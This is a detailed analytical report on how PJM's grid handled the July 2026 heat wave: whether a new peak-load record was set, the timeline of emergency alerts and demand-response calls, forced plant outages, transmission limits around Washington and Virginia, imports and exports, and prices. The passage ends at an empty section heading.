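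The peak figure was still preliminary a month after the last deadline. In an October 15 article, *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, PJM's head of system operations reported "a new preliminary record for peak electricity use" of about 168,000 MW (Souder, 2026). The word "use" is misleading because the figure includes several thousand megawatts of demand that customers were supposed to cut.

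PJM still marked its June 2025 peaks as preliminary in February 2026, so the delay does not by itself suggest bad news. Peak figures can also change. PJM's account of 2025, which PA Environment Daily (2026) reproduced on January 1, put the June 23 peak at about 162,400 MW. PJM's annual report lowered it to 161,297 MW, and the unrestricted figure in PJM's list of summer peaks is 160,649 MW.

The total drop is about 1,750 MW. A revision that size would lower the 2026 estimate to about 166,400 MW, between the two versions of the 2006 record. The comparison is loose, because PJM did not say whether the 162,400 MW figure was hourly or instantaneous, or whether it included demand response. Still, it shows that a correction larger than the 1,229 MW margin would not be unusual.

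The final figure should appear among the summer peaks that PJM posts under its *Load Forecast Development Process*, next to the weather-normalized peaks. That figure may not settle whether the record fell if PJM then ranks it beside the metered 165,563 MW.

### Which comparison is fair?

The case for metered load is that it was measured and is the load that plants and power lines had to carry. Power that a steelworks would have used but didn't does not heat a transformer. PJM has also based its record on metered load for years, and changing the basis in the year when doing so produces a new record would look like an attempt to get one.

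The weakness of metered load is that PJM's own decisions affect it. In 2006, customers cut about 1,370 MW at the peak. In 2026, PJM asked for more than four times as much. If it had not asked for any cuts on July 2, metered load would very probably have set a record. With enough demand response, a grid operator could keep meeting higher demand without breaking its metered record.

PJM also uses unrestricted load in its long-term forecast to avoid counting demand response twice. It already counts demand response as a resource that can meet demand, so using the lower, metered peak to decide how much capacity to buy would count the same cuts again. PJM made the same argument about the heat wave in its July 10 statement, describing its estimate of unrestricted load as the "true demand" the system would have had to serve without the cuts.

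That is a good argument for using unrestricted load in both years, but PJM did not do so. Micek and Hanson both compared the 168,158 MW with the metered 165,563 MW from 2006, a margin of 2,595 MW. The margin over the unrestricted 2006 figure of 166,929 MW is 1,229 MW, less than half as large.

Most people want to know whether customers wanted more electricity on July 2, 2026 than ever before. Unrestricted load is the better measure for that question, and the load to exceed is 166,929 MW. But the answer then depends on an estimate that could still change by more than the margin.

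### Cuts that neither figure includes

The definition of unrestricted load in PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) leaves out electricity that customers save for their own reasons, so it isn't quite the same as what they wanted to use, either.

The best-organized of these reductions in demand come from firms trying to avoid peak-hour charges. By July 31, Plante's firm had warned its clients of nine days that might be among the summer's five highest for demand, the first on June 11 and the last on July 16. Clients had an obvious reason to shut down machines on July 2 but not on July 3, a holiday, because holidays don't count toward the five.

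High prices have a similar effect. The day-ahead price for July 2 at PJM's western trading hub was $479 per megawatt-hour, which Micek reports as a record for any summer day. Besides its program for customers with a capacity commitment, PJM has economic demand response, in which customers offer to cut their use when the price makes it worthwhile. Some customers belong to both programs. Baker explains that PJM applies the load management rules where the two overlap, which should keep it from counting the same cut twice.

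Rooftop panels also supply some power between 5 and 6 p.m., and there were hardly any in 2006. If more firms avoid peak charges now than in 2006, as the business of selling alerts suggests, both effects reduce metered demand more in 2026 than they did in 2006. In that case, total consumption on July 2, including the panels' output, was closer to a record than metered demand was.

The unrestricted figure could also overstate the load PJM would have faced without demand response, because some firms in demand response programs may have shut down anyway to lower their bills. If PJM credits such a firm with a cut, the figure includes electricity the firm would not have used even without PJM's call. Nobody has published an estimate of this overlap for July 2, and it would be difficult to calculate because it depends on why each firm switched off.

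### Why headlines said both "near record" and "record"

The earliest reports relied only on metered load. On July 3, a few hours before that day's peak, Reuters covered PJM's second day of emergency calls in *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs as electricity use nears record peak* (McLaughlin, 2026). Four days later, E&E News reported in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) that demand had reached 162 GW and that PJM thought the record would probably have fallen without demand response. PJM had not yet presented the 168,158 MW figure to its operating committee.

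Dajewski did so on July 9, under the label "All-time Peak", and PJM's public statement followed a day later. Micek's report opened by reporting an all-time record that broke a 20-year-old one, and quoted Lockwood's caution further down. Some accounts omitted the caution. The *PJM Bulletin*, a newsletter from the clean-energy trade group Advanced Energy United, reported that PJM had "achieved a new all-time system peak load". On July 13, FactSet used only metered load and wrote that demand had fallen short of the record, though it thought demand would almost certainly have set one if customers had not cut their use.

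None of these reports got the metered or unrestricted figure badly wrong. They differ mainly in which one they put first, and readers who saw two of them could easily have thought PJM had revised its figure for the day.

In the E&E News report, Storrow mistakenly called the 162 GW peak the second-highest PJM had ever recorded. It would be third in PJM's ranking, behind the 2006 record and the 163,853 MW of July 21, 2011. FactSet also seems to have overlooked the 2011 peak, which was only 15 years earlier, when it described the 2026 peak as the highest in nearly two decades.

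July 2, 2026 ranks first, not second, if each peak is counted as PJM's control room saw it at the time, with the territory PJM then had. On that basis, the 2006 peak was 144,644 MW and the 2011 peak was 158,450 MW. July 2 exceeds both even on metered load, which thousands of megawatts of cuts had reduced. Dajewski's slide lists "Record peak load served reliably" among the week's successes. PJM almost certainly meant the 168,158 MW, which it did not serve, but the 162,200 MW it did serve was also more than it had ever supplied in a single hour.

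## Which emergency steps did PJM take, and in what order?

PJM prepared for a week and then took most of its emergency steps in about six hours on July 2, 2026. The first demand response customers, whom PJM pays to use less power, had to start cutting their use at 1:30 p.m. At 5:36 p.m., with load near its peak, PJM ordered every power plant around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory to produce as much as it could immediately, and every demand response customer there to cut as much as it could. PJM did not lower the voltage or cut off anyone's power. On July 3, it called on demand response customers hours earlier than it had the day before and limited its most drastic measures to a smaller area.

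*Manual 13: Emergency Operations* (PJM, 2026) sets out the steps PJM's dispatchers can order and what its members must then do. PJM's operating agreement obliges members, which include utilities, plant owners and demand-response aggregators, to follow its directions in an emergency. PJM issues alerts a day or more ahead so that members can prepare. It issues warnings in real time, usually before actions, which are orders. Dispatchers may skip steps, change their sequence or issue several at once.

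The manual contains two sequences of emergency steps with nearly identical names. PJM uses the capacity sequence when the region as a whole is short of generation. It uses the transmission sequence when the power exists but the lines cannot carry enough of it into a particular area. PJM used both on July 2, and which one it used affected whether suppliers faced penalties.

### Preparation, June 25 to July 1

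At 11:30 a.m. on Thursday, June 25, PJM issued a hot weather alert for its western region for June 29, and for its whole territory from June 30 to July 3. It generally issues one when it expects several humid days above 90°F, or above 93°F in Dominion's and East Kentucky's territory. Under the alert, plant and line operators look for maintenance they can put off. Plant owners also check their fuel and update the data PJM uses for scheduling, such as how long each unit takes to start. These alerts are common in summer, and PJM had already issued three that month for the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion.

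Half an hour later PJM recalled plants from maintenance. Owners had until just after midnight on June 29 to finish the work, and PJM would count any unit still down after that as a forced outage. PJM did not recall units on planned outages, which are overhauls that owners schedule well ahead, but asked how soon they could return if necessary. The recall stayed in force until 7 a.m. on July 6.

Over the next few days PJM held calls with transmission owners, state officials and neighboring grid operators, and asked the US Energy Department for two emergency orders. Transmission owners postponed work on their lines. According to Dajewski, crews also made several emergency repairs around midnight, when load is low, so that the lines would be back in service for the afternoon peak.

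PJM declared EEA 1 for July 1 at 11:12 a.m. on June 30. It issues this alert when its plan for a day includes demand response or "maximum emergency" generation, which is output that owners hold back in normal operation for reasons other than cost, such as a unit having few permitted running hours left. Under the alert, members must stop any risky testing of their equipment, and PJM tells neighboring operators that its supply may be tight. PJM renewed the alert for July 2 at 4:18 p.m. on July 1, and for July 3 at 4:10 p.m. on July 2, before that day's load had peaked.

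Six minutes after the first EEA 1, PJM issued a low voltage alert. Heavy load lowers the voltage on long transmission lines. If voltage falls too far, equipment can disconnect automatically and the drop can spread. Under the alert, PJM studies where voltage might drop too low, and plants and transmission owners report how much voltage support they can provide.

PJM then issued a heavy load voltage schedule warning on the morning of July 1, and again on July 2 and 3. In this warning, PJM tells transmission operators to switch on their capacitors, which raise voltage, and disconnect reactors, which lower it. These steps let the lines carry more power safely without customers noticing.

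These measures were enough for July 1, partly because PJM had fewer plants out of service than it would have a day later.

### How PJM calls on demand response

Customers join voluntarily, but once they have made a capacity commitment, they must cut their electricity use whenever PJM calls for it during the contract hours.

Customers earn one payment for the commitment itself, even in a summer when PJM never calls, much as a power plant earns money for being available. They earn another for the electricity they do not use when PJM calls. PJM posts instructions for the aggregators in an online system, specifying which zones and customers have to act, and the aggregators carry them out. A call lasts at least an hour.

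Each site registers with a lead time of 30, 60 or 120 minutes. A supermarket might turn down its air conditioning within half an hour, while a factory may need two hours to stop a production line without spoiling the product. Long lead times make demand response less useful against a sudden failure. If a power plant trips offline at 5 p.m., a customer with a two-hour lead time would respond too late for a 6 p.m. peak.

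PJM divides these customers into two classes, pre-emergency and emergency, based on their environmental permits rather than how much they sacrifice. Emergency customers reduce their use of grid power by running their own generators, which their permits allow only once PJM has declared EEA 2. All other customers are in the pre-emergency class.

PJM can therefore call every pre-emergency customer in the region and remain at EEA 1, as it clarified in the September 2025 revision of its manual. The EEA 2 declaration on July 2 showed that conditions were worsening that afternoon, and it also allowed the emergency customers to start their generators.

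PJM can also call on demand response in only a few zones at a time. In an update on hot weather on May 18 to 20, PJM (2026) reported using about 710 MW of pre-emergency demand response in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones, and 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio. Both calls were meant to relieve overloaded lines. The July calls covered the whole region, and the cuts aggregators expected on July 2 were more than seven times the May total.

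### July 2, hour by hour

PJM first called the demand-response customers who needed the most notice. At 11:30 a.m. it called customers in the pre-emergency class who needed two hours' notice, and at 12:30 p.m. it called those who needed one hour. Both groups had to start cutting their power use at 1:30 p.m., more than four hours before the peak. PJM called the 30-minute customers in the eastern zones at 3:45 p.m., to start at 4:15, and those in the western zones at 4:45, to start at 5:15. The 4:45 call is missing from PJM's operations log but appears in its summary of demand response for the two days.

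This sequence makes sense when the forecast is uncertain. Dispatchers have to decide whether to call on customers who need two hours' notice before they know how the afternoon will develop, but they can hold those who need only 30 minutes in reserve. The drawback is that the early groups have to cut their use for longer. Customers who began at 1:30 p.m. had to keep their use down for eight hours.

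At 4:49 p.m. PJM followed its voltage warning with a heavy load voltage schedule action. It had transmission operators confirm that their capacitors were on, and it had generators on lines of 230 kilovolts or less produce more reactive power as needed. Reactive power is the part of the power flow in an alternating-current grid that supports voltage but does no useful work. Generators on the highest-voltage lines kept some reactive power in reserve in case a line failed.

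This action is easy to confuse with a voltage reduction, which has the opposite aim. In a voltage reduction, utilities lower the voltage in local networks so that customers' equipment draws less power. PJM did not order one during the heat wave.

**At 5:00 p.m.**, PJM called all emergency demand response and declared EEA 2. Hanson quotes PJM as explaining that, at this level, an operator can no longer provide its expected energy requirements but can still keep its minimum reserves. The call came late for the peak because the two-hour customers had until 7:00 to respond, more than an hour after load reached its highest reading. They could still help in the evening, when solar output fell faster than demand.

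At **5:18 p.m.**, PJM issued a maximum generation emergency action for the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion. This action lets PJM order plants to produce maximum emergency generation, whereas under an EEA 1 alert PJM only plans to use it. Dispatchers usually start with combustion turbines and save steam plants for later, because a steam plant already running below full output can serve as a fast reserve. The action also lets PJM ask its members and neighbors for emergency power at whatever price they bid.

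By then the strain was greatest around Washington and in Virginia. Between 5:00 and 5:27 p.m. PJM issued seven post-contingency local load relief warnings, six of them in Dominion's territory. Each warning identifies a line, transformer or other piece of equipment that would exceed its limits if something else failed. The local utility then has to be ready to cut off customers nearby, because PJM may have no other quick remedy. A single warning is routine, but seven in under half an hour is a stronger sign of strain. PJM's log for June lists 72 by June 26, and there were 68 during the heat wave. Power was also expensive in Dominion's zone, where S&P Global reported that day that the real-time price had reached $989 per megawatt-hour.

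At **5:32 p.m.**, PJM warned utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion that it might direct data centers and other large customers to switch to their own backup generators. PJM told the utilities to prepare, but the warning did not require anyone to switch. The authority for such a switch would have come from a federal order, whereas emergency demand response is based on a contract.

**At 5:36 p.m.**, PJM ordered the BGE, Dominion and Pepco zones to deploy all resources. Running plants had to go to full emergency output. Idle plants that could start within 30 minutes had to do so without waiting for instructions, and slower ones had to phone PJM before starting. Demand response customers had to cut their electricity use immediately, whatever their lead time. For emergency demand response customers in the three zones, this was 24 minutes earlier than previously required for those with a one-hour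 lead time and 84 minutes earlier for those with a two-hour lead time.

PJM reserves this order for emergencies that develop quickly, such as the unexpected loss of a plant or line, when it may otherwise have to lower voltage or cut customers off. The manual places the order before the backup-generator warning, but PJM issued it four minutes after, which suggests that conditions were changing too fast for the usual sequence. Hanson reports that some generators tripped offline as load neared its peak, and that outages and line limits were causing problems in these zones.

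Load reached its highest reading at 5:55 p.m., 19 minutes after the order. PJM then withdrew its measures over the course of the evening:

| Measure | Ended, July 2 |
|---|---|
| Backup-generator warning | 8:20 p.m. |
| Order to deploy all resources | 8:30 p.m. |
| Maximum generation action | 8:40 p.m. |
| Heavy load voltage action | 8:50 p.m. |
| Emergency demand response | 9:00 p.m. |
| Pre-emergency demand response | 9:30 p.m. |

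PJM last released the customers contracted to cut their power use (demand response). This was cautious, and it let power plants and transmission lines return to normal limits before several thousand megawatts of load came back.

### Trade with neighboring grids

PJM also curtailed power exports during the heat wave. When supply is tight, it can recall exports, starting with non-firm sales, which buyers know it may interrupt. Dajewski puts the total curtailed at about 26,500 megawatt-hours, of which some 4,000 were firm. Some of that power had been bound for MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest.

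Recalling exports can shift a shortage to a neighboring grid. Under the manual, PJM first consults that grid's operator. If the recall would force the operator to disconnect customers, PJM tries to be flexible, unless it needs the power to avoid disconnecting customers itself.

As a second measure, PJM used transmission loading relief, a North American procedure for cutting power sales that overload a particular path, including sales between other companies. The path was AP South, a group of lines that carries power toward Virginia and Maryland. On July 2 the procedure reached level 5, at which operators can cut even firm sales. PJM needed the power, but it gave up about 12,200 megawatt-hours of imports over the heat wave to free capacity on those lines.

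### July 3 and the weekend

On July 3 PJM took most of the same steps, but it called on demand response earlier:

| Step | July 2 | July 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emergency, 120 minutes' notice | Called 11:30 a.m., due 1:30 p.m. | Called 11:00 a.m., due 1:00 p.m. |
| Pre-emergency, 60 minutes | Called 12:30 p.m., due 1:30 p.m. | Called 11:00 a.m., due noon |
| Pre-emergency, 30 minutes | Called 3:45 p.m. (east) and 4:45 p.m. (west) | Called 1:00 p.m. |
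| Emergency class and EEA 2 | Called 5:00 p.m., due 5:30 to 7:00 p.m. | Called 2:00 p.m., due 2:30 to 4:00 p.m. |
| Maximum generation action | 5:18 p.m., Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 5:03 p.m., BGE, Dominion and Pepco |
| Heavy load voltage action | 4:49 p.m. | 5:05 p.m. |
| Backup-generator warning | 5:32 p.m., Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 5:22 p.m., Dominion |
| Deploy all resources | 5:36 p.m., BGE, Dominion and Pepco | Not used |

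The largest change was in the emergency class. On July 3, even its slowest customers had to be cutting their power use by 4 p.m., while on July 2 they had until 7 p.m. unless they were in one of the three zones under the order to deploy all resources. PJM has not given a reason for the change, but it looks like a response to the previous evening. The earlier deadline made EEA 2 last six hours and 45 minutes on July 3, compared with four hours on July 2, even though load was lower, so its duration is a poor guide to how serious each day was.

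The maximum generation action on July 3 was one of PJM's transmission emergency steps. PJM needed extra output in three zones to protect the lines and did not declare a wider shortage of generation. At 6:32 p.m., while still under EEA 2, it seems to have sent New York about 100 MW from reserves that Northeast grid operators share, after the state lost several generators and imports. The support ended after 18 minutes.

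At 4:46 that afternoon, PJM had warned the same three zones that it might need demand response on July 4 as well, but it did not call for any that day. A low voltage alert stayed in force until 9 p.m. on Saturday, and by Sunday only the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion were still under a hot weather alert.

### Why suppliers faced no capacity penalties

PJM's summary of the demand response calls includes the note "No PAI events". PAIs are performance assessment intervals, the periods in which PJM imposes its heaviest penalties on suppliers, including both plants and demand response aggregators, that fall short.

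On the capacity ladder, an order to deploy all resources, a voltage reduction, or an order to cut off customers always starts such an interval. A maximum generation action starts one only if PJM is also short of primary reserve, the extra power it can obtain within ten minutes. Calling on demand response does not start one, even at EEA 2.

The maximum generation action of July 2 was on the capacity ladder. Dispatchers issue a primary reserve warning when the reserve falls below its requirement, but PJM's log contains no such warning for that day. The most likely explanation for the lack of penalties is that PJM still had enough primary reserve. The order to deploy all resources was on the transmission ladder, where no step starts a performance assessment interval.

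PJM had added that exemption to the manual only eight days earlier, in a revision that took effect on June 24 and removed references to penalty triggers from the transmission ladder. A draft from early June gave July 23 as the effective date (PJM, 2026). If PJM had kept that date, the July 2 order might have exposed suppliers in the three zones to penalties for almost three hours. The revision also contained new rules on backup generators, which seem a more likely reason than the exemption for moving the date up.

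There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Suppliers sell capacity to cover the region's peak, and a plant owner in Maryland is not responsible for a lack of transmission lines into Baltimore. But a local plant that fails in such an hour does more harm than one elsewhere, and without the penalties its owner loses less when it fails.

### How far up the ladder did PJM go?

The table lists the steps in the manual's usual order. It shows demand response as unused on the transmission ladder, but the regional calls had already covered the three zones.

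| Step | Capacity ladder | Transmission ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emergency demand response | July 2 and 3 | Not used |
| Emergency demand response | July 2 and 3 | Not used |
| Primary reserve warning | Not used | Not on this ladder |
| Maximum generation action | July 2 | July 3 |
| Call for unpledged, voluntary cuts | Not used | Not used |
| Voltage reduction warning | Not used | Not used |
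| Cuts in utilities' own offices | Not used | Not used |
| Deploy all resources | Not used | July 2 |
| Backup-generator warning | Not used | July 2 and 3 |
| Backup-generator action | Not used | Not used |
| Load dump warning | Not used | Not used |
| Voltage reduction | Not used | Not used |
| Load dump | Not used | Not used |

For the region as a whole, PJM stopped at the fourth of the capacity ladder's ten numbered steps. PJM issues a primary reserve alert a day ahead if it expects its reserves to fall short, and the log contains none for July 2 or 3. PJM had expected a difficult day, but apparently not a reserve shortage.

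The three zones around Washington and in Virginia came closer to losing power. The next step there was the backup-generator action. The American Public Power Association says PJM would take this step only after exhausting the available generation and demand response, and would give large customers 15 minutes to prepare to switch to backup generators. Under the manual, PJM issues a load dump warning at the same time, telling utilities to prepare to disconnect customers.

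A voltage reduction would have come next. PJM normally orders a cut of 5 percent, which lights and many appliances tolerate. In recent tests, this lowered load across the region by only 0.7 percent. At the July 2 load, that would have been about 1,100 MW, less than a fifth of the cuts that aggregators expected from demand response.

The last step is the load dump, PJM's term for load shedding. Utilities have five minutes to disconnect the amount of load PJM orders. Their plans must give priority to hospitals, police stations and equipment that keeps gas flowing to power plants, and they rotate the outages among neighborhoods where they can. In a capacity emergency, PJM may not cut off customers in one zone solely to cover a shortage in another, so the blackouts might not affect the whole region.

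The number of unused steps is a poor measure of how much more strain the grid could have handled, because one failure can make PJM skip several of them. In August 2025, an equipment failure at a single substation caused a small load dump near Baltimore. After the heat of May 2026, PJM concluded that losing one critical plant or line serving the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones would have forced it to use the backup generators. It has not published a similar finding for July 2, but its orders that evening suggest that the margin in those zones was also thin.

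### Were there any blackouts?

PJM did not cut off any customers for lack of supply between June 29 and July 5. Storrow reported only localized outages during the heat wave, in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin. New York, Wisconsin and most of Michigan are outside PJM, so these outages are not evidence that PJM ran short.

Local outages are common in hot weather even when a region has plenty of generation, because a neighborhood transformer can overheat or a storm can bring down a line. Thunderstorms with damaging winds crossed PJM's territory over the holiday weekend and probably left some homes without power. Hanson credits PJM and its members with avoiding service disruptions, but that can only refer to the high-voltage grid and its supply.

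## Why was supply so tight at the peak?

About a tenth of PJM's generating capacity was out of service when load peaked at 5:55 p.m. on July 2, 2026. The remaining plants could meet that load and keep some reserve, but only because demand response customers were using several thousand megawatts less than usual. Later in the evening, non-solar plants had to produce even more because solar output fell faster than load. Lines toward Virginia, Washington and Baltimore were also at their limits, so spare capacity farther west could do little to help those areas.

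### The supply balance

The 180,200 MW in PJM's summer outlook is operational capacity. *Operations Assessment Task Force 2026 Summer Study* (Patel, 2026) puts it at 180,219 MW as of April 1. This includes plants that their owners wanted to close but that federal orders or special contracts keep open. PJM counts only 4,811 MW of solar and 1,413 MW of wind toward the total because it does not rely on their full output.

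At the load peak they produced much more than that. Load was 162,713 MW and net load, which is load minus solar and wind output, was 148,990 MW. Solar and wind were therefore supplying about 13,700 MW, more than twice the 6,224 MW in PJM's count. A further deduction for weak sun or wind would be a mistake at that hour. It is simpler to take solar and wind out of the capacity figure and compare the other plants with net load:

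| | Load peak, 5:55 p.m. (MW) | Net load peak, later (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational capacity | 180,219 | 180,219 | PJM's spring count |
| Solar and wind in that count | −6,224 | −6,224 | PJM's spring count |
| Outages | −18,363 | −18,363 | Preliminary; assumed unchanged later |
| Other plants available | 155,632 | 155,632 | Estimate |
| Net load | −148,990 | −153,498 | PJM's readings |
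| Left for reserves and exports | 6,642 | 2,134 | Estimate |
| Primary reserve requirement | −3,500 | −3,500 | PJM's planning figure |
| Left for exports | 3,142 | −1,366 | Estimate |

At 5:55 p.m. PJM had enough supply to keep its ten-minute primary reserve and meet the 1,427 MW of firm exports in its summer plan, with about 1,700 MW to spare. Later in the evening, by this estimate, it was almost 1,400 MW short even without any exports.

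Both columns already include the effect of demand response. If customers cut the full 6,113 MW that aggregators expected, without those cuts PJM would have been short by about 3,000 MW at the load peak and 7,500 MW later.

The estimate could easily be off by a few thousand megawatts. Some of the outages were at wind and solar farms, which the table already excludes. Pumped-storage plants cannot run at full output all evening. The table also leaves out imports and any output above a plant's normal rating. PJM recorded no reserve shortage that evening, so the final figure is probably too pessimistic.

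The table may also count some outages twice, because Patel's note describes the capacity figure as "UCAP", a measure that normally allows for breakdowns in advance. But for nuclear plants, at least, PJM seems to have counted nearly the full output. It counts them at 32,770 MW, and they produced 32.4 GW on average during the heat wave, according to *First U.S. Summer 2026 Heat Wave and Power Generation* (Pyziur, 2026).

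Patel also reports that 97 percent of PJM's demand response is in the pre-emergency class. The emergency customers PJM called at 5 p.m. could therefore add only about 200 MW, so their late start barely distorts the estimate of unrestricted load. Most of the reduction came from customers PJM had called earlier.

### Plant failures

Forced outages at the July 1, 2 and 3 peaks were 14,856 MW, 18,363 MW and 18,071 MW, respectively. They reached a high of 19,395 MW during the heat wave, which Dajewski gives as 10.6 percent of capacity. PJM compares these figures with an average of 12,800 MW on the ten highest summer peak days of the previous three years, almost exactly the amount it had assumed in its summer plan.

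Outages at the July 2 peak were about 5,600 MW above the average for such a day, and this excess was nearly as large as the demand response PJM called on. Total outages also exceeded 15,000 MW, the most PJM could handle at the 90/10 forecast, according to Fryfogle's spring assessment. PJM got through the peak partly because load was slightly below that forecast and partly because it had other sources of power, including 3,250 MW from plants running beyond their environmental permits.

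Dajewski groups the outages by fuel (coal, natural gas, renewables and other) and by cause (plant equipment, ambient air, environmental limits, and other or unknown), but gives figures only for the totals, so the share of each fuel and cause is uncertain. The total probably also includes some maintenance that ran past the June 29 recall deadline.

"Ambient air" means weather that lowers a plant's output without breaking anything. A gas turbine draws in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it. Hot air is thinner, so the turbine takes in less of it and produces less power. PJM counts the lost output as an outage even though the plant is running.

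However, thin air is unlikely to explain the 3,500 MW jump in outages from July 1 to July 2. By July 3 the region's average high was back at its July 1 level. If heat alone had reduced output, outages should have fallen back too, but they fell by only about 300 MW. Breakdowns that took more than a day to repair fit this pattern better.

Unit trips caused a brief reserve shortage around 11:45 a.m. on July 2, just after the first call for demand response, according to PJM's operations report for July. The generators that tripped near the peak did so at around 5 p.m., according to the PJM statement that Micek quotes. Large steam plants usually take hours to restart after a trip, so PJM could not expect those units back in time for the evening.

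### The evening problem

Net load reached 153,498 MW after total load had begun to fall. This was 4,508 MW higher than at the load peak, so solar and wind output must have fallen by that much more than load did. Air conditioners kept running in hot homes and offices as the sun got low.

The other plants must also raise their output quickly enough, and steam plants respond slowly. PJM's software compares available reserves with the requirement every few minutes. When reserves are too low, dispatchers can approve a "shortage case", which raises prices to attract more supply. It does not mean that customers are losing power. PJM approved several during the heat wave:

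| Day | Time | PJM's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 29 | 7:59 to 8:20 p.m. | An overloaded line; solar fell faster than steam plants could ramp up |
| July 1 | 7:59 to 9:05 p.m. | Many line limits; solar fell faster than expected |
| July 2 | 11:45 to 11:55 a.m. | Unit trips |
| July 5 | 5:40 to 5:55 p.m. | Few resources to spare; about 2,400 MW of solar lost in 25 minutes |

Reserves ran short on the evening of June 29, when load peaked at only 144.2 GW, but not on July 2, when net load was presumably far higher. Demand response most likely explains the difference. PJM had not used it on June 29 or July 1, but on July 2 kept at least some of it in effect until 9:30 p.m. On July 3, PJM called on demand response specifically to increase reserves for the evening peak, according to the American Public Power Association.

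### Lines into Washington, Baltimore and Virginia

The balance for the whole region leaves out transmission limits, which can keep a plant's power from reaching some customers. Operators limit the combined flow on certain groups of lines, called interfaces. The limits on the interfaces into the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones depend on voltage, which drops as more power flows in, so PJM must stop adding flow before the lines reach their temperature limits.

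AP South is one of these interfaces. Power sent from a plant in Ohio to Virginia divides among all the available lines, so raising the plant's output pushes more power across AP South. If the interface is already at its limit, PJM has to leave the extra output unused or cut power sales that use the same path.

According to its log, PJM cut such sales from 6 p.m. to 11:15 p.m. on July 2, and again from shortly before 1 p.m. on July 3 until 10:30 p.m. on July 4. Load had fallen a good deal by then and PJM no longer needed demand response, so the transmission problem lasted a day longer than the regional shortage.

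PJM issued 28 post-contingency warnings about individual lines and transformers on July 2, and 14 of them concerned equipment in Dominion's zone. For all 14, PJM noted that no generation or switching was available to relieve the equipment, so cutting load was the only remedy if something else failed. For all six warnings in the Chicago zone, PJM could have solved the problem by changing the output of nearby plants.

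PJM's spring study had not predicted this. Patel reports "no reliability concerns" about imports into the Baltimore and Washington zones, even though the study included a 90/10 case. But the study assumed about 5,600 MW less in outages than PJM had on July 2. Outages inside these zones also strain imports more than outages near Chicago do, because the replacement power has to come in over the crowded lines.

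Patel also names two long outages in Dominion's territory that could affect the summer: a transformer at Bristers and the 500-kilovolt line from Goose Creek to Brambleton. On July 2, PJM had warnings in effect for a line at Bristers and a transformer at Goose Creek. If the two outages were still under way, they probably pushed more power onto that equipment.

These zones had already been short of local supply in May, when PJM called demand response there during a hot spell. *Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) puts PJM's peak on May 19, during that spell, at 136,222 MW. Maintenance outages are more common in spring, but the region as a whole had far less load than in July.

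Nobody has published an estimate of how much power the line limits stranded on July 2. Dajewski told PJM's operating committee that PJM used every available generator that day, so the amount may have been small at the worst moment. Imports that PJM had to give up account for part of it.

### Imports and exports

PJM normally sells power to its neighbors in extreme weather. In its summer outlook, reproduced by PA Environment Daily (2026), PJM warned that it would have less to spare in 2026 because its reserve margins were shrinking. The heat wave also covered much of the eastern United States. MISO's demand on June 30 was its highest in at least ten years, Storrow reported, and New York's operator declared an energy watch because its reserves were falling. New England's operator expected "exceptionally tight operating conditions" for the evening of July 2.

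S&P Global found that at 1:50 that afternoon, PJM was scheduled to export 1,134 MW to MISO but was actually receiving 1,352 MW. About 700 MW was also arriving from New York, close to schedule. The reading at the MISO border doesn't prove that PJM was a net importer, because electricity follows the physical network rather than contracts, and power bound for one neighbor can cross PJM's border with another.

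PJM's hourly totals are better evidence. Hanson reports that PJM was a net importer for part of July 3 and part of July 4 after it cut exports. Over the whole heat wave, however, PJM also lost imports, including about 1,200 megawatt-hours that other operators cut. These losses offset about half of its export cuts, leaving a net gain of about 13,100 megawatt-hours.

That is also why the balance for the evening of July 2 leaves out trade. PJM has published the total cuts but has not given a figure for its net trade at the hour of highest net load. A change from the planned 1,427 MW of firm exports to a small net import would have closed the gap in the table.

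### Which plants met the extra load?

Coal and gas plants supplied nearly all of it. Pyziur compares average hourly output during the heat wave with the week before:

| Source | Week before (GW) | Heat wave (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 43.6 | 55.0 |
| Coal | 14.3 | 24.2 |
| Solar and wind together | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The nuclear plants were already running near full capacity. Coal output rose by about 69 percent, drawing on capacity that sits unused in milder weather. At the evening peak on July 2, gas plants produced more than 70 GW, or over 40 percent of load, according to FactSet. FactSet also describes coal as flat, which seems to contradict Pyziur. FactSet probably means that coal plants ran steadily from hour to hour once they were on, while gas plants followed load as it rose and fell during the day.

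The weekly average understates solar's daytime contribution because it includes the nights. Solar and wind supplied about 8 percent of load at the July 2 peak, but unlike gas and coal, they could not increase their output to meet higher demand.

### What the prices indicate

The day-ahead price at PJM's Western Hub for July 2 was $479.27 per megawatt-hour, a summer record but well below the $890.01 that Micek gives for a winter storm in January 2026. Torres wrote that day-ahead prices for July 2 cleared above $2,000. The $479.27 figure is an average over the 16 on-peak hours, so it doesn't show the highest and lowest prices. Four hours at $1,500 and twelve at $140, for instance, would average $480.

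FactSet found that real-time prices averaged $348 across PJM from July 1 to 3, compared with $64 for the year to date. In Dominion's zone, they averaged $467, compared with $98. The dollar gap between Dominion and the rest of PJM widened, as expected when transmission lines are full. But prices rose more than fivefold across PJM and slightly less than fivefold in Dominion, so the shortage cannot have been only local.

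Some of the highest prices may reflect PJM's rules as well as the cost of generation. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, explains that when no plant can relieve an overloaded line, the pricing software applies a penalty, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour. These penalties accounted for $9.43 of the $20.79 increase in the average real-time price between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

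The monitor objects that PJM often triggers the penalties by entering a line limit about 5 percent below the real one. It considers about 94 percent of such cases incorrect and wants PJM to justify the lower limits with a proper analysis. Its figures end in June and include many cases caused by a winter storm. If PJM did the same on July 2, the lower limits would have raised prices and could have kept some power from reaching Virginia. But a safety margin is easier to defend on an evening with 14 warnings for which the only remedy was cutting load.

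A few days had a large effect on the month's prices. PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) gives an average price of $102 for July, up from $59 a year earlier. Yet average load fell by 1 percent, according to Modo Energy's *PJM in July 2026* (2026). Modo calculates that July 1 to 3 accounted for 56 percent of what a battery could have earned that month from the difference between each day's low and high prices.

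### Was PJM short of plants, or just unlucky?

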